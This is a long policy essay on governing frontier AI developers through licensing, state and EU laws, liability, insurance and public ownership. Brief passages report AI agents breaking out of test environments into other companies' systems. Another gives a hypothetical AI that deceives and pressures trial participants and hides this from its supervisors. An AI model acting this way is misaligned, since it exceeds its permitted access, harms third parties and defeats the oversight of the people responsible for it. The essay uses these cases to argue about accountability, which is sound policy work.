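Powerful people supported licensing at the time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a licensing scheme, quotes Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in favour of licensing requirements and risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, told senators they needed a licensing regime with guarantees of security before deployment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed to make licences conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reports, and to let regulators audit applicants.

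Congress enacted none of this. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it and a year later signed a milder law, SB 53, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

The idea of requiring government permission returned in May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking. The Trump administration was reportedly considering requiring developers to get clearance before releasing certain models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In June Trump chose the voluntary 30-day route instead.

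On 9 September, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposes common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research. These duties would fall only on the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. OpenAI had resisted regulation until then, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes the statement as a reversal. Lehane did not ask for a licence, which Altman had supported three years earlier. He wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he named no agency that could order a company to do it.

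On 29 September Trump and six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty. The accord may be most useful as a draft for Congress, which could later turn the same promises into legal duties.

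In October 2026 a writer for the progressive news site Common Dreams dismissed the accord as "self-regulation" and proposed that developers should not sell shares to the public until Congress created a federal licence. Anthropic was preparing a share sale that might raise more than $100 billion, and its draft prospectus reportedly warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The writer starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. States grant this protection assuming that someone can compensate the victims of any harm a company does. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale the prospectus describes, so the writer concludes that the state must control the activity beforehand, through licensing, independent testing and legal authority to halt it.

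On this view, the share sale would make a licence harder to introduce later. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, so a pause would be very expensive. Once pension funds held the shares, millions of households would also have a financial interest in preventing a pause. The proposed licence would therefore include a power to pause training or deployment that no computing contract could override. Developers would also need insurance and compensation funds.

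The essay has a point about the computing contracts, but they bind Anthropic whether or not it sells shares. Private investors want a return too. Selling to the public also forces a company to disclose more, and the warnings the essay quotes come from a document that Anthropic drafted for that purpose. The stronger reason for acting before the sale is that Congress can attach conditions to something a company wants, and it loses that bargaining power once the sale is over. The essay offers precedents, including the federal licences that Congress required when it opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954.

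### What the laws require in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, two important laws on frontier developers, are already in force. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a second California law, SB 813, take effect on 1 January 2027.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state laws share a template. A large developer must write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Under California's definition, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

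SB 53's penalty section (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026) punishes a large developer that fails to publish a required document, hides an incident or breaks its own safety plan. In the last case, California is enforcing a rule that the company wrote for itself, so a developer that promises more takes on more legal risk, which is a poor incentive. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

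Illinois went further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)).

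SB 813 provides for assessors but does not require anyone to use them. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a California agency must act by 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. The office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that it would create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

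The EU's AI Act has much stronger enforcement. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine one that refuses. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the power to fine began in August 2026.

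| Law and status | What a large developer must do | Who checks | Largest penalty | Can anyone stop a training run or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, but cannot stop a training run |
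| California SB 53, in force | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents and summaries of risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation | No, the penalty section provides only for fines |
| California SB 813, from January 2027 | Nothing, since assessment is voluntary | Assessors that a state agency designates | None for staying out | No |
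| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | New oversight office, Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million | No such power in the governor's announcement |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents, pay for a yearly audit | Private auditors, emergency agency, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | No such power in the lawyers' summaries |

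None of these laws requires developers to get a licence. Even the Commission's powers are mostly useful after a developer has put a model on the market, when copies or stolen information may already be in the wrong hands.

The American fines would matter little in the running example. Suppose the developer's published plan promises three extra months of testing for any model that scores this close to the danger level. Releasing at once would then be illegal in California, but the fine would be at most $1 million, while waiting would cost $2 billion. The company already expects to lose $0.5 billion from a possible disaster, so a fine would have to add $1.5 billion to make waiting the cheaper choice. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue reaches that sum only for a developer with revenue of $50 billion or more, and it would change the decision only if the company expected the Commission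 to catch it and impose the maximum. In Illinois, the yearly audit might find the broken promise months after the release.

Companies have reasons to comply besides avoiding fines. Breaking a published safety promise gives journalists a story and victims useful evidence if they sue, and some managers obey the law on principle. But a chief executive who considered only the fine and the profit from breaking the law would ignore every state law in the table. A licence would stop that person even though a $1 million fine would not.

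No federal statute overrides the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. But only Congress and the courts, not an executive order, can overturn a state law (Mondaq's *What To Expect In AI Regulation In 2026*). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)).

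The most important federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the largest models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An earlier draft by the same two members proposed audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Over the three months in the example, the fine could reach about $90 million per violation. The draft would have required auditors, but not developers, to hold a licence.

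The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stronger state laws and replace only weaker ones, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. There was still no comprehensive federal law when Keith (2026) reported on the debate on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told the audience at that debate that even a three-year freeze on state rules would be too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

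### An outside supervisor who can stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to give outsiders the power to stop developers without waiting for legislation. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this leaves out three things that make bank supervision work. The bank does not control the supervisor's pay, the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order in steps that everyone knows beforehand, and the supervisor can ultimately act, for example by freezing a product.

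Each laboratory would have an internal supervisory team, paid from a fund that all participating laboratories contribute to and an independent body administers. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to halt work would not report to the chief executive, and a published list would define what that person could halt: training runs above a set amount of computing, releases of models above a set level of capability, and agents working outside a sealed test environment.

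A developer could agree to all this by contract, without a new law. In the example, the supervisor could hold the model for three months without bearing any of the $2 billion cost. But the contract's list of cases would have to include models that score close to the danger level, as this one did. If it included only models above that level, the decision would stay with the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that companies may write the list so that it never applies. They want rules on what evidence a stop requires, a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, and a fast right of appeal.

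They also admit that a contract "binds only those who sign it". A laboratory that would lose years of work by stopping could withdraw, restructure itself or move the work to another country. To make leaving expensive, they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with supervised laboratories. They also want the stops to take effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed, so that the first signatory does not have to stop alone. They expect these measures to hold only willing laboratories, and conclude that lasting oversight will need a statute with licences, compulsory reports and sanctions.

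Their historical example is the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with one another before the United States had a central bank. It examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel those that failed, a job that later became statutory. Banks needed the other members to do business, which gave the clearing house an advantage that an AI supervisor would lack. But developers need computing power, so a supervisor might gain a similar advantage if the large cloud and chip companies promised to refuse unsupervised customers. It isn't clear why those companies would promise this, since they earn a great deal from selling computing power and some of them develop AI models themselves.

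Banking also shows that a supervisor may not use the powers it has. Switzerland's regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest measure, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that such comparisons illustrate a principle but do not prove that it would work for AI. Three of them develop tools for the kind of decision records the paper recommends, so they have an interest in seeing them adopted.

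### Would licences protect the leading companies?

Opponents say licensing would protect the companies that already lead. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) suggests that readers ask why Anthropic wants regulation. The argument is that a large company has lawyers to handle complicated rules, while a startup with little money stays out of the market. Critics close to the White House said much the same about OpenAI's call for national rules, according to NDTV. Supporters of oversight concede part of this. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the largest laboratories can most easily absorb the fixed costs of oversight.

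How much a licence burdens small competitors depends on whom it covers. California's computing and revenue thresholds already exempt a startup that adapts someone else's model. Lehane asked for the same kind of limit, which a company trying to burden small competitors would be unlikely to do. The main obstacle for newcomers at the frontier is the price of computing power, and a licence application costs little compared with Anthropic's commitments of more than $500 billion.

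A licence would still burden a newcomer that has just crossed the threshold. If tests and paperwork cost every applicant $50 million, a company earning $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, and one earning $500 million would spend 10%. A government could remove most of this difference by paying for the tests itself and charging each developer 0.1% of revenue, which would come to $500,000 for the smaller company. Delay is harder to even out, because a young company may run out of money while it waits. A fixed deadline for the agency's decision would help, as would requiring the agency to handle applications in the order they arrive.

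Some governments have limited the number of taxis in a city, which benefited existing licence owners by keeping rivals out. The AI proposals instead set a standard that any number of developers could meet. Incumbents could still gain by helping to write a standard that suited their own methods, which is one form of regulatory capture.

Exempting small companies altogether would solve the competition problem but give up some safety. As training gets cheaper, a small developer may one day build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the harm from that weapon would not depend on the developer's revenue. If only the largest companies could afford to show that such a model was safe, the government would do better to pay for small developers' tests than to exempt them.

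## The case for liability and insurance

A licensing agency has to judge whether a developer's tests are good enough. Supporters of liability think no official has to make that judgement, because a company that must pay for its accidents will judge its own tests correctly.

In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell, who worked out much of the theory, considers a company that spends x on precautions. An accident then happens with probability p(x) and does harm h. The best level of precaution for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, the company's expected costs are also x + p(x)h, so it chooses that level. In the earlier release example, a company that had to pay the full $500 billion after a disaster would wait the three months, even though no official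 had seen its test results.

Courts usually apply a different rule, negligence, and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Judges must therefore work out what proper care was, which is difficult for a technology that few people understand, and they can require only precautions they can observe. A company that took proper care also pays nothing for any harm it still causes. If a model would earn $1 billion but cause $2 billion in expected harm even with every sensible precaution, its developer would release it under negligence but not under strict liability.

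Strict liability also avoids part of the problem of incomplete contracts. A court only has to determine who caused an accident and how much harm it did, not how much safety a developer lost by cutting its tests.

### Shavell's four grounds

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

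Liability is better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than officials do. Frontier developers know how they trained their models and see the test results first. A regulator that cannot tell one developer's risks from another's has to set a single standard, which will be too strict for the safest company and too lax for the most dangerous. But test results are an unreliable guide to how a model behaves in use, so the developers' advantage may be small. Intelligence agencies may also know about attackers the developers have never heard of. A company that underestimates its own risk will also underestimate the damages it may have to pay.

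Liability is better suited to everyday harms than to catastrophes because it depends on the developer's ability to pay. A large developer can easily compensate a customer who lost money by following a chatbot's bad advice, but probably no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic.

A developer is more likely to escape a lawsuit when victims cannot trace the harm to it. The law professor Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects AI harms to be easier to trace than those of climate change, where nobody can link a particular flood to a given tonne of carbon dioxide. But liability will still miss some harms. In his example, a company publishes a model from which foreign rivals learn, and a third company then feels pressure to hurry and releases something dangerous. No court would make the first company pay. Victims may also depend on the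 developer to tell them what happened. Anthropic, for example, found intrusions by its models by searching its own test transcripts, but a company that expects to be sued over whatever it finds has a reason not to search.

If a criminal misuses a model, the victims can sue the criminal, who usually has little money. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, found that when users cannot pay, holding only them liable leads to too few precautions by users and too few safety features in the product. This supports making the developer liable as well.

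Liability is cheaper to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after someone is hurt. For frontier AI the saving is small, because a regulator would have few companies to supervise. An agency that cost $500 million a year would cost far less than the $10 billion of expected harm from one doubtful release.

Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment, and leave typical private injuries mainly to liability. Frontier AI involves both kinds of harm, which suggests using both instruments. Shavell (1983) examined that combination in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. The regulator sets a minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, which spares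 the safer companies some needless expense.

An example with invented figures shows when this works. Two developers could each cause one accident. One developer's accident would do $500 billion of harm and the other's $2 trillion, but the regulator does not know which is which. A developer that spends x billion dollars on precautions has an accident with probability 1% × e^(−x). Victims win compensation 80% of the time. The table gives the cost of precautions plus expected harm for the two companies together. Even with perfect information, the lowest possible total is $6.61 billion.

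| What each developer can pay | Liability alone | One standard for both, no liability | Standard and liability together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm it does | $6.66bn | $7.05bn | $6.63bn |
| At most $250 billion | $13.89bn | $7.05bn | $7.05bn |

Liability does better than the standard when the companies can pay in full, and adding a low standard helps slightly. If they can pay only $250 billion, liability alone costs nearly twice as much as the standard, and adding liability to the standard changes nothing.

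### What developers are liable for now

The state laws on frontier developers do little to make them pay for harm, because the fines stay small no matter how great the damage. Victims have to rely mostly on general tort law, which means proving that the developer was negligent and that its negligence caused the harm.

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link where technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a hospital whose computers failed would have to rely on other laws.

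Of two US Senate bills from 2025, one would expand AI developers' liability and the other would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue over AI systems under federal product liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. The shield would not cover recklessness, and it concerns mistakes in professional work rather than catastrophes.

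### When the harm is larger than the company

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it could not pay in full for the harm it might do. This inability to pay is also one reason Sappington and Stiglitz's auction would fail for frontier AI.

Suppose a $5 billion precaution would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. Society would gain 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twice the cost. But a company that can lose at most $1 trillion would gain only 0.1% of that, or $1 billion, so it would not take the precaution, even if the courts worked perfectly and its managers considered only expected costs.

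Here the company is liable for only a tenth of the expected harm. In the most harmful case of the earlier worked example, a private developer had to bear 37% to 94% of the expected harm to match a public one.

A limit of $1 trillion is roughly what investors might think the largest AI startups are worth. NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* (2026) gives reported targets of $1 trillion or more for Anthropic's share sale and between $830 billion and $1 trillion for OpenAI's. But victims could not collect anything like that amount, because the valuations rest on future profits that a catastrophe might wipe out. Shareholders would then lose $1 trillion, which gives them a reason to be careful, but victims would share only the remaining chips, cash and contracts.

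In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main reason for carelessness in the AI industry, which seems to contradict the example. He considered which developers could pay a sudden bill of about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon certainly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Based on their finances in mid-2025, it was uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic could raise the money from investors. The conclusion surprised Trout, who had earlier argued that inability to pay was the main reason.

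Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, and he wanted to know what insurance could add. The catastrophe in the example would cost $10 trillion, 500 times as much. A company worth $1 trillion would take into account the full loss from a $20 billion accident, and perhaps from the $500 billion accident in the earlier release example, but only a tenth of the loss from a $10 trillion one. Trout's finding is therefore a good reason to expect liability to work on large developers for accidents of moderate size. It is little evidence about the worst cases, for which he thinks commercial insurance is impossible.

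Trout thinks other pressures matter more than how much developers would owe for an accident. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Developers believe they are in a race for an enormous market, and safety research that prevents rare disasters wins few customers and produces results that rivals can copy. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. If he is right, liability reforms that only make companies able to pay will not be enough.

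### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes to make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. A court cannot collect $10 trillion after a disaster, but it can collect a smaller sum after a minor accident that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages for each participant, so the company also pays for that risk.

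This could change the company's decision in the $10 trillion example. After a near miss, the company would owe $20 billion in damages without the precaution and $10 billion with it. If a near miss were certain to occur and reach court, the precaution would save the company $10 billion, twice its cost. If the chance were one in five, the expected saving would be $2 billion, plus the $1 billion that the company already counts, and the company would still decline. The chance has to be above 40% for the precaution to be worth its cost to the company. Courts could make up for a lower chance with larger awards, as long as the company could still pay.

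American law makes such awards difficult. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they grant punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than ordinary damages. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to one. He thinks state courts could change these rules, but he would prefer legislation because companies need to know about the liability before they act. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

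A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, before a failure has revealed how dangerous a system is. This is a fair reply, but a regulator that guesses badly can revise its rule, and a company cannot plan around damages that a jury will set years later.

Weil concedes a more serious weakness. Some catastrophes may come without a near miss, and a developer confident of this would have no reason to fear punitive damages. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agreed that companies might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones. A developer could, for instance, train its agents not to break into other companies' systems during tests while leaving their underlying tendencies unchanged. Weil would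 therefore make the award depend on how closely the small accident is connected to the large risk, which would make the jury's task even harder.

### Compulsory insurance

A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has no reason to insure against one, because the insurance would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Legislators can require it to buy insurance anyway. The insurer then charges a yearly premium based on the risk, so the company pays for possible accidents in advance. If taking more care lowers the premium, the company has a reason to be more careful.

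Insurers can also act somewhat like regulators. Trout notes that they may inspect customers, refuse cover to those who ignore safety standards, and pay for research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Weil would require developers to carry more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover a model nor raise enough capital to do without insurance could not release it. The insurer would then have much of the power of a licensing agency, but with its own money at stake.

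An insured company has less to lose from an accident and may be less careful, a well-known problem that economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer can see how careful its customers are. Shavell points out that when insurers cannot see this, compulsory cover makes things worse, and a ban on liability insurance might even be better. An insurer of AI developers would have as much trouble measuring the risk as a regulator.

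Another limit is the size of the cover, since $20 billion of insurance would pay for 0.2% of a $10 trillion harm. Even an insurer that knew the risks exactly would lower the premium by only 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million, for a precaution that costs $5 billion.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, still recommends compulsory cover, for reasons that do not depend on how large the cover is. An insurer can insist on more tests without losing customers to a faster rival, at least if it covers the whole industry. It can also pay for safety research that benefits every developer, and it may be less optimistic than a startup's founder. Trout wants a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own together, to cover only catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies largely exclude. He would ban developers from getting this cover from an insurer that they alone own.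 Some evidence, including research on drilling companies, suggests that compulsory insurance works in other industries, but the accidents there are smaller and much more familiar. A monopoly insurer owned by the leading developers might also set terms that suit them, and an insurer can't do much about people who misuse a model deliberately.

Trout has suggested that the state charge developers a premium for disasters that private insurers cannot cover, which would work like a tax on risk. Shavell's example of such a tax is a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution. The firm could not pay for the accident, but it could pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. In the AI example, the tax would be $20 billion without the precaution and $10 billion with it, so the company would spend $5 billion on the precaution to save $10 billion in tax. This solves the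 problem that the company could not pay for a disaster. But officials would need to know that the precaution lowers the chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the main attraction of liability was that they did not need this kind of information.

### Making investors pay

Courts sometimes make one party pay for harm that another caused, as when an employer pays for an employee's accident. Shavell notes that this liability occasionally reaches lenders, and that lenders and parent companies can prevent harm by refusing to provide money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in frontier developers, and each is worth trillions of dollars.

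If investors with another $4 trillion at risk backed the company in the example, the combined amount at risk would reach $5 trillion. The company would then take the precaution, because 0.1% of $5 trillion equals the $5 billion cost. The investors would want to inspect the developer's work and perhaps veto releases, so some of the residual control rights would move to people with more to lose.

Unlimited liability works less well for small shareholders. After a public share sale, a pension fund with 0.01% of the shares could neither inspect a developer nor stop a release, and the liability might deter it from investing. Legislators could limit the duty to investors with board seats or large holdings, though an investor could then stay just below the threshold. Lawsuits would also cost more because there would be more defendants. Investors would charge the developer for the added risk, which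 would leave it with less money to pay victims.

If large shareholders had to pay for a developer's accidents, a government that took a large stake would have to pay too, unless Congress exempted it.

### The nuclear bargain

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because one accident could ruin them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which capped the companies' liability. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, this helped encourage private investment.

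Today the owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more harm than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, whether or not they were involved. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the limit at about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion for 95 reactors. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* adds a possible surcharge of 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. With the surcharge and the site's own insurance, the total is a little over $16 billion. If the money runs out, Congress has committed itself to determine whether more relief is needed, but has not promised to provide it. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1978.

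In return, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) explains, reactor owners accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences. Victims are therefore more likely to win than in an ordinary lawsuit, but their total compensation is capped. Because owners share the payments, each also has a reason to care how the others run their reactors.

Suppose an accident did $100 billion of harm. The industry would pay about $16 billion, and taxpayers or the victims would bear the remaining $84 billion. The company responsible would lose its reactor and pay about $166 million for each reactor it owned. Its managers would have made all the decisions about staff, repairs and training that the regulator had left open. The liability ceiling moves most of the risk of a very large accident to the state without giving the state any more control over how the company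 works. In nuclear power, that control comes from separate laws, which require licences and allow inspections.

A similar ceiling would weaken an AI developer's incentive to take precautions. In the $10 trillion example, a company that could lose no more than $16 billion would value the precaution at $16 million, compared with $1 billion under ordinary law. Each company's share of the pooled payments would also need to be much larger, because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Six companies would have to promise $2.5 billion each to raise $15 billion.

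Weil rejects Price–Anderson as a model for AI. In his view, regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so it matters less that the owner's liability is limited. Nobody knows which rules would make a very capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk and keep looking for ways to reduce it. But since no developer can bear the largest risks, even his plan leaves part of them with the public unless the punitive damages work as he hopes.

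### Does liability lead to nationalisation?

In September 2026 Palantir's Alex Karp told CNBC that AI companies might ask to be nationalised because of the "unlimited risks" of what they build. He thought that developers who warned of catastrophe privately believed the state would have to own them, since otherwise their clients would sue. He also doubted that such a company could sell shares to the public. He said that asking the government to take over was "the only way to deal with this kind of liability".

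Companies' liability is limited, even though the risk may be close to unlimited. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, and victims usually have to prove that the company caused the harm and was careless. The judgment-proof problem is that companies face too little liability for catastrophes, which is the reverse of Karp's point.

Handing over the company would not usually make sense for its owners either. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion and has a 0.2% chance of a disaster that would leave it worthless. Its owners' expected loss is $2 billion. Giving the government 50% of the business, as Karp spoke of doing, would cost them $500 billion, and he expected the company's value to collapse if it did so. Owners who cared only about expected value would agree only if they thought a disaster was more likely than not, or if the government paid them for the shares.

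Developers that want protection from lawsuits can ask for it without giving up private ownership. The nuclear companies got a cap on their liability and stayed private. The developers' conduct in 2026 does not fit Karp's account well either. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and the 5% stake that Altman reportedly floated would have left OpenAI in private hands. Karp also said he did not know what the government would do.

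He may still be right that large lawsuits would lead the government to intervene. Insurers exclude most catastrophes, and a developer that lost a $20 billion case might need government help, especially if the armed forces depended on its models. Ministers could reasonably ask for shares or a veto in return.

Nationalisation would also weaken liability as a way of making developers careful. Weil observes that private lawsuits and most regulation start to break down as safeguards if governments nationalise AI. In the United States, people can sue the federal government only where Congress allows it, and the main law allowing suits over officials' negligence excludes many policy decisions. Congress could require a state-owned developer to compensate its victims, but taxpayers would fund the compensation, and managers who skipped tests would not have to pay any of it themselves.

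## The case for public ownership, whole or partial

If an AI system caused a catastrophe, its developer could pay for only a small part of the damage, and the public would bear the rest. Supporters of public ownership argue that whoever would bear the loss should also make the decisions that could cause it. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government took on most of the risk of a very large nuclear accident while private owners kept control of their reactors. Under public ownership of AI developers, the government would both bear the risk and control the systems that create it.

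### Decisions that no rule foresaw

Some dangers in AI development arise when developers aren't asking a regulator for permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own tests, when there was no release for an agency to refuse. The outcome depended on how well the staff had sealed the test environment, how many agents they ran and how closely they watched them. Legislators could now write rules on all three, but the next incident will probably depend on something else.

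An owner can act on problems it did not foresee. If an experiment at a state-owned developer worries a minister's adviser, the minister can have it stopped that afternoon and replace a manager who refuses. A regulator has to find a rule or licence condition that covers the experiment, and a company that disagrees can go to court. Hart and colleagues similarly noted that a government can dismiss a general on suspicion.

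An owner can also order work to begin, while a licensing agency's main power is to refuse. Suppose that a better way of keeping agents inside test environments would cost $200 million to develop and would be worth $100 million to each of five developers. No developer would spend $200 million to gain $100 million, even though the five together would gain $500 million. A state that owned one of them could order the work and give the result to the others. It could also pay a private developer to do the work, but officials would first have to know that it was worth doing, and the developer's engineers would probably know that sooner.

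The argument from catastrophe is simpler. The $1 trillion company in the earlier example turned down a $5 billion precaution because its losses could not exceed a tenth of the harm. A government owner would count the full $10 billion in expected savings to the public, so it should pay for the precaution. This would not require courts to collect damages or anyone to insure the developer.

This argument applies better to governments than to ministers, because a minister who spent the $5 billion would almost certainly never be able to point to a disaster that it prevented, while opponents could criticise the spending at once. Ownership also loses much of its advantage if an agency can suspend a licence on suspicion, since the agency could then stop the worrying experiment almost as fast as an owner could. The owner would still be able to tell the developer what to do, as well as what not to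 do, and to settle the many small matters that nobody submits for approval.

### Who wants public ownership, and why

The best-known plan for a government takeover was mainly about national security. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that Washington would take charge as AI approached superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He expected the Pentagon and Congress to be discussing a government project by 2026 or 2027. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* summarises the plan as the government bringing the AI laboratories and the main cloud providers into a voluntary consortium. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and protect its models from theft. He argued that a comfortable lead would also help safety by giving the country room to slow down.

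No such project existed by December 2026, but industry leaders had considered the idea. In March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Sam Altman said that it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) were a government project, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. He added that this did not seem very likely.

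In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the two developers may never make lasting profits. Their models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and rivals give away models that are nearly as good. If investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each of them in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, and local or regional owners would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities.

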